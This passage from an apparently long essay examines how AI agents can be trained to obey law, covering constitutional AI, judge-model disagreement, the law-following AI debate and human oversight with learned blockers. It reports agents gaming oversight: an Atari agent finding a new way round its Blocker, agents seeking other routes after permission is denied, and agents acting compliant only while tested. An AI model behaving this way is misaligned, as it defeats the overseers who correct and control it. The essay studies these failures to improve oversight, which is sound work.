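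Testing alone also doesn't train the agent to comply, so a firm that leaves the law out of training may only discover that its agent is unlawful. The firm would do better to train with one judge and test with another. A separate judge would also have tested Byrd's trading agents better than the classifier that had guided their training. The second judge should use a different model and be given narrower questions, and the firm should run it on conversations with the kinds of customer the agent will meet, including vulnerable ones. Before choosing judges, the firm should reconsider the reward. Williams and colleagues advise against optimising for user ratings at all, and a firm depends much less on its judge when the agent gains nothing by misleading people.

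## Legal text as the training signal: language models that interpret the rule

The judging model in the chatbot experiment answered a general question about harm. A designer could instead give it the text of a law, such as the EU's ban on manipulative AI, and ask whether the agent broke that law. If the model's estimated probability of a breach is v, the designer can apply a penalty of λv or use a veto that removes training examples where v exceeds a threshold.

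Using legal text as the training signal avoids having to translate the law into a formula, which can go wrong even for simple rules. *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (Nay, 2023) cites an experiment in which 52 programmers each automated the enforcement of speed limits. Given the same driving data, their programs issued significantly different numbers of tickets. When a language model judges compliance from the text instead, the training signal depends on how that model interprets the law.

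### Constitutional AI

AI developers first used the method with general principles instead of statutes. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, trained an assistant at the AI company Anthropic to be harmless without asking people to label harmful replies. They wrote 16 short principles, which they called a constitution. The training began with imitation:

1. A model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt that invites a harmful reply. When a user asks how to hack into a neighbour's wifi, for example, it recommends an app.
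2. The same model criticises its reply under a randomly chosen principle. One asks in what ways the reply is "harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous, or illegal".
3. The model rewrites the reply to meet the criticism. The researchers repeated this four times, drawing a principle at random each time.
4. Another model learns to imitate the rewritten replies, along with ordinary helpful ones.

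Reinforcement learning followed:

1. The new model writes two replies, A and B, to each prompt.
2. A judging model reads both, with one randomly chosen principle, and estimates which reply fits it better. If it gives "A" a probability of 0.6 and "B" 0.2, the label is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75 in favour of A.
3. A third model, called a preference model, learns from these labels to score any reply. Its training data combined 182,831 of them with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness.
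4. The score becomes the reward.

People who compared the assistants found this one less harmful than those trained on human labels, and about as helpful. But too much training made it harsh, and it added stock phrases of comfort to most replies to harmful prompts. Rewording the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help. The researchers also tried letting the judging model reason before it answered. This produced labels close to 0 or 1, which they had to limit to the range from 0.4 to 0.6 to stop the assistant from learning extreme replies.

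As a template for law, the method lacks a way to decide which of two conflicting principles prevails. Each comparison uses a single principle, and the preference model combines the resulting labels into one score. A court has to choose between conflicting principles, and Neufeld's supervisor could do so because somebody had written down which norm was superior.

### Written principles in 2026

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) describes how the leading laboratories use written specifications for their models. OpenAI's Model Spec requires models to comply with applicable law and ranks instructions in a "chain of command". Anthropic's 2023 constitution for Claude borrowed from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. The 2026 version no longer incorporates those texts, but is meant to give more guidance on conflicts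 between values. These specifications have become longer and more detailed, and some models now consult theirs before answering, as well as learning from it in training.

An instruction to obey "applicable law" does not specify which law applies. Kolt and colleagues list several possibilities, including the law of the place where the agent operates, where its servers are, where its developer is based and where the people it affects live. An American shop's sales agent that talks to a customer in France might have to pass both the US and the EU tests of unfairness. The companies publish few details about the role of law in training, and Kolt and colleagues conclude that developers do not generally design current systems to comply with the law.

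### Learning a standard from court opinions

Court opinions, unlike statutes, contain many worked examples. Nay proposed using them to teach models legal standards, especially fiduciary duty, which requires someone such as a trustee or company director to act in another person's interests. In one of Nay's examples, an investor tells an AI adviser to maximise her chance of having a comfortable minimum of wealth at retirement. The adviser acquires assets that are worth a fortune on paper, but she can't sell them without collapsing the price. She could not have listed every such problem in advance, but she could have told the adviser to act as her fiduciary.

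Nay argues that AI reverses Kaplow's comparison of costs. A standard is expensive to teach to a model but cheap to use afterwards, because the model can apply it to new situations without waiting for a court.

To test how well models understood the duty, Nay took more than 18,000 US opinions from 2018 to 2022 that mentioned a breach of it and kept the 1,000 that discussed it most. A language model broke each opinion into steps consisting of a state of affairs, an action and a "legal reward", meaning the court's view of that action. In one case, a bank left members of its retirement plan in expensive funds when cheaper share classes with identical management were available, and the label was "negative". Further filtering left just over 500 opinions, with a median of seven steps each.

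Nay then gave models the state and the action and asked them to predict the label. A small OpenAI model from 2020 was right 27% of the time, and two successive models from 2022 scored 73% and 78%. Always giving the same answer would have scored about 50%.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest, and the labels had weaknesses that would matter in training. The model that scored 78% had also generated the labels, and no lawyer or paralegal had yet checked them. In the bank example, three of the six steps describe what the plaintiffs "allege", so some labels may show only that an accusation deserved a hearing, not that the court found it true. Court opinions also over-represent disputed conduct, because few people sue over an adviser who behaves normally. An agent trained only on them would see many borderline cases and few examples of ordinary good service.

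Nay's longer-term proposal was to use such data for reinforcement learning, with legal judgments replacing the opinions of paid raters. That would base the reward on decisions by people with the authority to make them, but only for situations that resemble decided cases.

### How well current models apply a standard

Newer models do much better on a legal question with a settled answer. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 a case that other researchers had given to 61 US federal judges. A passenger is severely injured in a car accident, and a court values her pain and other non-economic losses at $750,000. Kansas caps such damages at $250,000, but Nebraska has no cap. Half the versions used a rule that applies the law of the state where the accident happened. The others used a standard that applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the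 case.

GPT-5 chose the legally correct state in all 200 runs, under both the rule and the standard, while the human judges did so in 52% of cases. Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, and only older models without step-by-step reasoning did slightly worse than the judges.

The experiment's designers gave the standard one right answer, the state where both people lived, so the experiment tested whether the model could find a settled reading rather than decide an open case. Some of the judges' errors may also have been deliberate. They applied the cap in 31% of cases, although the law required it in 46%, and they departed from the law more often under the standard, perhaps because they thought it unjust to deny a badly injured woman full compensation. Posner and Saran warn that a model's strict adherence to formal law could be dangerous if such departures help the law develop and keep public support.

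GPT-5 also had far more material to work with than a judging model usually gets in training. It was given another judge's findings of fact, a memorandum from each side and the full text of every authority they cited. Earlier models were much less consistent on disputed questions. Posner and Saran cite a study in which researchers asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 which of two parties should win a case. When the researchers repeated the questions word for word, some of the models gave inconsistent answers to as many as half of them.

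### Measuring disagreement

An agent cannot learn a stable reading of a rule if its reward depends on which model judges it. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to measure this dependence. The paper begins with an example in which GPT-4 operates a lift under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let a human come to harm. During an imagined virus lockdown, GPT-4 shut a couple inside to protect them. It later let them out, reasoning that keeping them there might do more harm than good. GPT-4 had moved from one plausible reading of the same laws to another.

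He and colleagues ask a panel of interpreters whether the conduct in a scenario s complies with a set of rules C. If P(y) is the share of the panel that gives answer y, the disagreement is the entropy

D(s) = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y)

summed over the possible answers. A panel of five that splits three to two has an entropy of

−0.6 log₂ 0.6 − 0.4 log₂ 0.4 = 0.44 + 0.53 = 0.97 bits

A four-to-one split gives 0.72 bits, and a unanimous panel gives 0.

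The researchers turned 56 principles from Claude's constitution into rules such as "your response must minimize overall threats to humanity". Five open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families then judged replies from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, against these rules. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model dissented in more than half the conversations. For the rule that replies must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", at least one dissented in more than 85% of them.

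He and colleagues then took the five rules that caused the most disagreement and tested them on 5,000 conversations, with and without instructions on how to interpret them. The twelve instructions were based on lawyers' methods. One was to read narrowly and keep to the text, another was to read broadly in line with the rule's purpose, and the other ten came from more specific maxims of interpretation. Disagreement was highest, or nearly so, when the models had no instruction. Many of the instructions reduced disagreement about a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for the rule about humanity's benefit.

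Choosing which instruction to give the models is a legal decision. Without an instruction on how to read the rules, all five models leaned towards broad readings on average, though most read a few of the rules narrowly. Telling every model to read narrowly may make them agree, but it also changes what the agent is allowed to do. A designer would need to know which approach the relevant courts take, and courts differ.

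### Rewriting the rule

The other way to reduce disagreement is to change the text, as a legislature or agency might. He and colleagues express the aim as finding the set of rules C that minimises

max over s of D_C(s) + λΩ(C)

where Ω(C) penalises undesirable changes, such as long edits. The formula targets the worst scenario, but in the experiments they reduced the average over a sample.

The method for revising the wording used a different panel, a single Qwen model prompted with each of the twelve instructions in turn. In one version, a smaller model saw three conversations that had divided the panel and proposed ten new wordings. The program kept the wording with the lowest average entropy and repeated the process until the improvement fell below 0.01. In another version, reinforcement learning trained the smaller model to write revisions, with a reward for agreement and a penalty for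 changing many characters.

The researchers tested the revised rules on 5,000 conversations that they had kept out of this process:

| Subject of the rule | Change in wording | Average entropy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torture and slavery | "discourage and oppose" became "not promote or condone" | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Privacy, family and property | "respect" became "not infringe upon" | 0.345 | 0.096 |
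| Freedom of thought and expression | "respect" became "not contain any content that violates" | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Threats to humanity | "minimize" became "prioritize actions that reduce" | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Long-term risks | "minimize" became "prioritize actions that reduce" | 0.337 | 0.016 |

With twelve interpreters, one dissenter gives an entropy of 0.41. Entropy for the rule on threats to humanity therefore started at the equivalent of one dissenter in every conversation and fell to about one in every thirteen conversations.

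The first three changes turn a duty to act into a duty to refrain. A reply about cooking pasta does nothing to oppose torture, so whether it complied with the original rule depended on how strictly one read the rule. It plainly complies with the revised rule, because it doesn't promote torture. Much of the original disagreement was probably about conversations to which the rule didn't really apply, and constitutional AI has no step for checking whether a rule applies.

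Seven people reviewed the revisions, and most saw no substantial change in meaning for the wordings in the table. (The paper's discussion of the torture rule swaps the old and new versions, but its list of results is clear.) A lawyer might disagree, because a law that requires shops to warn customers about defects demands much more than one that forbids shops to hide defects.

### Agreement on the wrong answer

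The main objection to this approach is that a panel can agree on a reading that no court would accept. For example, the rule "every reply complies" would produce unanimous judgments, and so an entropy of zero. The penalty for edits makes such a drastic rewrite unlikely, but it is based on the number of characters changed, so it would barely penalize deleting the word "not", which can reverse a rule's meaning. He and colleagues concede that making judgments more consistent does not guarantee that they match what the rule's author intended.

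A panel with lower entropy can be less accurate. Suppose each of five judging models is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time, but the panel is unanimous in only about a third of cases. If all five learned the same misreading from similar training data and always err together, the panel is right only 80% of the time and its entropy is always zero. Using one model under twelve instructions, as in the rewriting experiment, makes shared errors more likely.

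A little direct evidence suggests that agreement among models is less reliable for regulation than for AI companies' own documents. In *BMMS* (2026), a panel of language models selected 30 passages as imposing obligations on AI systems, and a human expert checked them. The expert agreed with 94.4% of the selections from AI companies' specifications, but only 66.7% of those from regulations on conduct. The size of this gap is very uncertain because there were so few passages.

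In defence, He et al. argue that law has the same problem and manages it through procedure. Courts follow precedent, use accepted methods of interpretation and strike down criminal laws that are too vague to guide anyone. These practices make decisions less arbitrary and let people plan, although they don't prove that a reading is correct.

That is a good reason to want consistency, but it doesn't make a panel's reading lawful. An appeals court's unanimous but poor reading binds the courts below until someone with authority overturns it, but the panel's reading binds nobody. Entropy is more useful as a warning. If the panel splits three to two on whether a sales message is unfair, the designer has probably found a borderline case and can ask a lawyer before training on it. A unanimous verdict is less informative, because a panel that would probably split over Hart's bicycles and roller skates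 might still agree about a situation nobody has imagined.

### The debate over law-following AI

Even with a perfect judging model, developers would still have to decide whether to aim at law at all. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argued in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that they should. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) summarises their case that an AI agent should refuse to break the law even when breaking it would serve the person it works for. Otherwise the market may reward "AI henchmen" that obey their owners regardless of the law. O'Keefe and colleagues consider law a more legitimate target than values chosen by a small group of developers, because it comes from a public political process. They would give AI agents legal duties without legal rights, and would require proof of compliance before deployment in high-risk uses, especially in government.

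Hernandez Delgado thinks the legal part of this is feasible. Spanish law already lets people sue or fine certain bodies that are not legal persons, such as investment funds. The technical part is more doubtful. An agent that optimises for the letter of the law will look for the nearest strategy that the wording doesn't block, as Alcaraz's taxi did when it waited until evening. To follow the spirit of the law, the agent has to work out what a rule is for, and Hernandez Delgado argues that this requires moral and social judgment. Getting an agent to follow the law then becomes the problem of aligning AI with human values, which the legal approach was supposed to avoid.

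The argument is right that the letter of the law is not enough, and Fuller made much the same point with his example of the truck in the park. But asking what a law is for is narrower than asking what is good. A judge who thinks a damages cap unjust can still work out why the legislature passed it from its text, its history and earlier decisions. In hard cases those materials don't settle the answer and judges rely more on moral judgment, so the two questions partly collapse into one. Hernandez Delgado also warns that an agent may merely act compliant while somebody is testing it, a risk that affects every training target, including values.

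Kolt and colleagues make a more modest claim, that law should be a lower bound. They want developers to use law as a source of rules, as a source of methods for interpreting any written instruction, and as a model for relationships of trust, such as that between a fiduciary and a client. An agent could obey the law and still behave badly, because law leaves much of life unregulated. They also accept that perfect obedience can be harmful, and that no well-designed agent should carry out laws that support genocide or slavery. An agent's designers would again need values from outside the law to decide which laws it should disregard.

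Kolt and colleagues suggest having agents follow the rules that would apply if they were human. This works well for copyright or fraudulent advertising claims, where a designer can check the conduct. It is less helpful for spoofing, since a human trader breaks that ban only by placing an order with the intent to cancel it. To deal with loopholes, they suggest that an agent might "accept" law as a standard for its conduct instead of merely avoiding penalties. This supports part of Hernandez Delgado's point, because a commitment to the law's purposes is itself a value that somebody has to instil.

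### What a court has and the pipeline lacks

A judging model in training does part of a court's job without most of a court's procedure:

| In a court | In constitutional AI | A partial substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides present arguments | The judging model sees the replies and one principle | Models that argue for each side before the verdict |
| The judge publishes reasons | Training uses only a score | Written reasons, with a published sample |
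| Earlier decisions guide later ones | Each comparison starts afresh | A store of past decisions for the judging model to consult |
| The losing party can appeal | Nobody contests a label | Lawyers who review some of the labels |

Reading arguments from both sides probably helps a language model interpret a rule. Posner and Saran cite a study in which GPT-4o accurately predicted the outcomes of real cases after reading model-written arguments for the plaintiff and the defendant. In training, the side of the person affected by the conduct is usually missing. For example, a record of a sales conversation shows what the agent told the customer, but not that the customer misunderstood it.

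Written reasons would let outsiders spot a bad reading of the law, if the verdict is really based on them. Kolt and colleagues caution that a model's written reasoning often fails to show why it produced an answer. Bai and colleagues found that their model's criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, although the rewritten replies were generally less harmful. A court of appeal can send a case back when the reasons are wrong, but in the pipeline a verdict has the same effect on the reward whether its reasons are good or bad.

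A store of past decisions would make the judging model's verdicts more consistent, but the model would soon be adding its own verdicts to the store. Nay, in *Aligning AI Agents with Humans through Law as Information*, would let only democratic institutions set new precedent. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, raises the related worry that AI agents that help write and interpret the law will also shape the rules that govern them. A designer can reduce the problem by filling the store with court decisions and regulators' guidance, and by treating the model's own verdicts as provisional until a lawyer confirms them.

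Appeal is the hardest feature to copy because there are so many verdicts. If lawyers reviewed one in a hundred of the 182,831 comparisons that Bai and colleagues used, they would have about 1,800 cases, which would take more than 900 hours at half an hour each. They could start with the cases on which a panel of models disagrees, but they would also need a random sample of the unanimous ones, since a misreading that every model shares produces no disagreement.

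## Human review: blocking unlawful acts during training

Lawyers who check a judging model's labels see conduct only after it has happened. A person who watches the training can block an unlawful act before it takes effect. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried this on agents learning to play Atari games, to see whether an agent could learn a task without making a single serious mistake.

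### The Atari experiment

Two of the researchers acted as overseers. For the first 4.5 hours of training, an overseer watched every frame of a slowed-down game:

1. The agent proposes an action a in state s.
2. If the overseer considers the action catastrophic, the game receives a safe action instead and the agent receives a penalty.
3. The program stores s and a, with a label recording whether the overseer blocked the action.
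4. A classifier called the Blocker learns from these labels to imitate the overseer. It then takes over permanently, and the game returns to full speed.

The Blocker is a shield that learns from examples, so nobody has to write the prohibition as a formula. The researchers set its threshold to block every catastrophic action, accepting that it would also block some safe ones.

An Atari character's death harms nobody, so the researchers chose which outcomes to count as catastrophes. They picked ones that an overseer could recognise easily and avert at the last moment.

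| Game | Catastrophe | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes close to the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | The agent dies on Level 1 | 0.0001 deaths per frame, against 0.005 without oversight |

Without oversight, the agents caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game.

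A penalty can fail to prevent catastrophes even when it outweighs any reward. In Pong and Road Runner, a comparison agent was penalized for catastrophes but not blocked from causing them. The agent never stopped causing them, even though the penalty was larger than anything it could earn in a game. The researchers traced this in Pong to forgetting. After the agent had learned to play well, its probability of attempting the forbidden move kept drifting between one in a billion and 0.3, and it had to repeat the mistake to relearn to avoid it.

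Road Runner was harder because dying could raise the agent's score. Level 2 takes a long time to master, and an agent that dies at the right moment repeats part of Level 1, where it earns more. An early Blocker stopped the agent's usual way of dying to repeat Level 1, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited for the Coyote, its pursuer, to kill it. That position looked unlike the others, which is presumably why the Blocker failed, and the death rate rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight.

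The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels among the 20,000 frames in the Blocker's training set. The retrained Blocker cut the agent's death rate from one in every 500 frames to about one in every 10,000, but did not eliminate deaths. The reduction is good evidence that human review helps, at least where a reviewer can see at once which labels are wrong.

### The hours a reviewer needs

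Saunders and colleagues estimate the overseer's time as

C = t × ρ × N

where t is the time per observation, N is the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs to learn from, and ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophe. In Pong, 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120 comes to about 4.4 hours.

Human review took this little time only because the untrained agent blundered so often. Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, ρ rose to around 100,000. If it had been that careful from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days of continuous watching. In Montezuma's Revenge, another game, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge it could fall from, and an overseer would need at least a year to watch them. The researchers concluded that their version of the method would not scale to more complex tasks.

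Legal judgments also take longer than checking a game screen. Korre, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Hate Speech According to the Law*, asked three people trained in law or criminology whether each of 100 hateful posts was prosecutable in Greece, Italy and the UK. After three hours of reading the laws, they spent about seven hours on the 300 judgments, or 84 seconds each. At that speed, reviewing the observations for Pong would have taken 465 hours.

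Suppose a trading or sales agent takes a million actions in training. Reviewing them all would take one person about 1,390 hours at five seconds each, or about 23,300 hours (13 years of full-time work) at 84 seconds each.

Robotics researchers have recently reduced the human workload by automating the decision to step in. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, trained a model that takes control of a robot arm when its progress stalls. Across five tasks, people had to control the arm in 14.6% of steps instead of 34.3%, and the success rate rose from 81% to 88%. But the model detects a lack of progress, which a spoofing agent earning a steady profit would not show. The follow-up, *UniIntervene++* (2026), keeps human takeover as a separate safety backstop.

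### Referring only the uncertain cases

A firm can also let a classifier decide the clear cases and send people only the uncertain ones. If the classifier refers 2% of the million actions, reviewers must read 20,000, which takes 28 hours at five seconds each or 467 hours at 84 seconds each.

Reviewing only the actions that the classifier refers to humans misses the cases in which it is confidently wrong. Suppose 1,000 of a million actions are unlawful, and the classifier blocks 600 of them, refers 300 and confidently passes 100. Even perfect reviewers will catch only the 300, because they will never see the other 100. If those 100 earn high rewards, the agent will learn to repeat them, as it did in the corner of the Road Runner screen.

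A random check of the passed actions gives some protection. Reading 10,000 of them takes 14 hours at five seconds each. If about 980,000 passed actions include 100 violations, a sample of that size contains one on average, and about a third of such samples contain none. Repeating the check during training is more useful because violations become easier to find as the agent commits more of them.

Referral works best if models make their mistakes on cases that people also find hard. Floro, Dhorasoo and colleagues (2026), in *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail*, tested this with 1,015 passages from French judgments, chosen to be difficult. Two legal experts decided whether the court had applied a particular article of the Civil Code without citing it, and a third settled the 339 cases they disagreed on. Two-thirds of the best system's false positives were among those disputed cases.

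False positives are less closely linked to expert disagreement than they seem. Two-thirds of them fell on cases that the first two experts disputed, but the third expert answered "no" in 93% of those cases, so disputed cases made up 56% of all the "no" cases. False positives scattered at random would have fallen on disputed cases almost as often. The other third fell on cases that both experts had found clear.

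### Reviewers who tire or click through

Referring more cases can also make each review worse. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first 25 cases and then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further case, down to a minimum of 20%. The reviewer had to catch the dangerous actions among 125 actions by coding agents. 42% of the dangerous actions got through when the system referred 64% of all actions, and 57% got through when it referred every action. Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumed fatigue, not from observing people.

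Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's requests for permission. This rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are probably harmless. According to the software vendor Hyrax, which relayed Anthropic's figures, human testers in a separate test stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while Anthropic's classifier stopped 937 (89%). The share that testers stopped fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

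Fatigue can't be the main explanation, because the testers missed more than four-fifths of the dangerous commands even when they were fresh. The figures also come from a company explaining why it had made automatic approval the default. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a different test, in which the classifier missed 81% of the risky actions in 128 ambiguous scenarios. The two tests are not directly comparable, but the second may be the better guide to how such a classifier would handle a vague prohibition, because vague prohibitions produce many ambiguous cases.

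Part of the problem is that reviewers may not see the information they need. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) adds that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself, as with a spoofer's cancellation of an order.

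Reviewers might do better judging whole plans than individual requests. Hyrax reports that users who approve nearly all individual requests reject 39% of the agent's plans, although they may reject many of them for reasons unrelated to danger. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites evidence that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often, so they may be supervising it differently rather than less.

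*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that agents look for another way to proceed when a user denies permission. A reviewer who blocks a misleading sentence from a sales agent may therefore soon have to judge a subtler version of it.

### When the agent acts too fast

Live review requires an environment slow enough for a person to react. Ashton doubted that the method would work on an exchange, because a trading firm can't slow one down the way Saunders and colleagues could slow down a game. Coscia's round of copper trades lasted about two-thirds of a second. An overseer who needed 0.8 seconds per observation, as in Pong, could not have finished reviewing the first order before the round ended.

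People can still review the agent's behaviour in a simulator, where they can pause the market and inspect all the agent's open orders before allowing the next one. A Blocker trained on their decisions could then run at market speed, though it would face conduct that the simulator never produced. Before release, reviewers can also test the finished policy in situations they choose, such as a market where other traders cannot see its bids. After release, they can review samples of its trading and withdraw the agent if they find a violation, though they cannot prevent violations that have already happened.

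If violations are rare, the samples have to be large. When a share ρ of order sequences is unlawful, a random sample of n sequences contains at least one violation with probability

1 − (1 − ρ)ⁿ

If one in 10,000 sequences contains a violation, a sample of 1,000 has only a 10% chance of including one. For a 95% chance, reviewers would need to read about 30,000 sequences, which would take 700 hours at 84 seconds each. A classifier could pick out suspicious sequences to read first, but with violations this rare, most of the sequences it flagged would probably be false alarms.

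### How far legal readers agree

These calculations treat the reviewer's answer as correct. With vague terms, two competent reviewers often give different answers. Researchers usually measure agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which two people agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each says "yes". Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. The two French experts agreed on 66.6% of cases and would have agreed on about 50% by chance, so their kappa was 0.33. One said "yes" in 50% of cases and the other in 67%, so a classifier trained on one expert's labels would learn a different standard from one trained on the other's.

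People do not even agree well on which words are vague. In *The challenge of open-texture in law*, Guitton, Tamò-Larrieux and colleagues (2024) paired 20 law students and had both members of each pair list the open-textured words in the same extracts from four European legal texts. ("Open texture" here includes ambiguity and ordinary vagueness.) Agreement within pairs averaged a kappa of 0.24, rising to 0.70 after the students had considered the words that only their partner had listed.

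The improvement is encouraging, but some students may have deferred to their partners. The researchers reply that the students' reasons for flagging words stayed much the same between rounds, which is evidence against random agreement but not against deference. The study also didn't examine whether any particular conduct satisfied those words. For designers, its most useful finding may be that around 60 to 66% of the clauses contained at least one open-textured term.

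Korre and colleagues did ask their readers about particular conduct. Average kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.19 under Greek law, 0.42 under Italian law and 0.43 under UK law. One post demanded deportations and added a slogan about a border wall. Two readers saw no clear racial motive, while the third took account of the political climate and considered the post prosecutable. The readers disagreed partly about how much context to consider, which a firm could specify in its instructions.

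Instructions help reviewers agree. In *Modeling Legal Reasoning* (2023), four law students classified how judges interpreted statutes, and they agreed more after the researchers gave them a chart that split the decision into simpler questions. But reviewers who mostly agree on the simpler questions can still disagree on the legal one. Korre and colleagues cite a German study whose readers agreed with kappas of 0.52 to 0.70 on which group a post targeted and what it did, but only 0.33 to 0.43 on whether it was punishable.

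Braun and Matthes (2024), in *AGB-DE*, had consumer lawyers judge whether clauses in German consumer contracts were potentially void. In a trial, two lawyers agreed on 76% of clauses. All the disagreements were about the law, not the contracts, and many came from vague terms such as "unreasonably long" payment deadlines. The lawyers agreed on readings of these terms and decided that any remaining doubt should favour the consumer. Such a rule makes labels more consistent, but a firm that trains an agent on them also adopts the preference for consumers in doubtful cases, whether or not a court would.

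The project spent about €110,000 on 3,764 clauses, or €29 per clause, and after the trial could afford only one lawyer for each clause. *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (2025) notes that many studies of legal language either use one annotator or do not report agreement, so a lack of recorded disagreement may only mean that no second annotator labeled the data.

Reviewers are also inconsistent about when to step in. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had two robot operators watch 100 videos of failures five times each and mark when they would intervene. More than half of the interventions differed in timing by over a third of a second. The training penalises the step just before an intervention, so it penalises the wrong step when an operator reacts late. *GAINS* reduces this problem by estimating the whole range of results an action might lead to and preferring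 actions whose worst results are least bad. Better timing would not be enough for spoofing, because a reviewer also has to decide which order in the sequence turned lawful trading into an offence.

### Asking the regulator first

A reviewer who blocks an order is predicting how a regulator or court would judge it, often years in advance. The Treasury futures trader who settled with the CFTC in May 2026 had placed the orders in 2019. Like a judging model, the reviewer decides without hearing from the other side. Reviewers may also lean towards their employer's interests. Braun and Matthes's lawyers worked for consumer organisations, and the researchers warn that a large company's lawyer might read the same clauses less generously.

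Firms can sometimes get an official answer before they act:

- An **advisory opinion** is a regulator's written view of a proposed course of conduct. The FTC issues them on substantial or novel questions. It can change its mind later, but it will not proceed against a firm for what it did in good faith reliance on the opinion, provided the firm disclosed all the relevant facts and stops promptly when told to.
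- In a **no-action letter**, a regulator's staff state that they will not recommend enforcement if the firm does what it has described. A letter from CFTC staff binds only the division that wrote it, not the Commission or a court, and only the firm it names can rely on it.
- A **regulatory sandbox** lets a firm develop and test a system for a limited time under a regulator's supervision. The EU's AI Act provides for these. A firm that keeps to the agreed plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith is safe from fines under the Act, but it remains liable for harm to others.

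The first two suit a learning agent poorly because the firm must describe the conduct in advance, and the agent may learn to do something that nobody described. Retraining can also change the facts the answer was based on. A sandbox works better because the regulator can watch the agent as it changes, but the protection ends when the firm leaves the sandbox.

Advisory opinions and no-action letters are more useful for settling a recurring question than for approving a whole agent. Suppose reviewers keep disagreeing about whether a sales agent may repeat an offer to a customer who has already declined it twice. One answer from the regulator could settle thousands of labels, and the firm could add it to its reviewers' instructions. The answer may take months. Until it arrives, the firm can have the Blocker stop the third offer, though it may lose some lawful sales.
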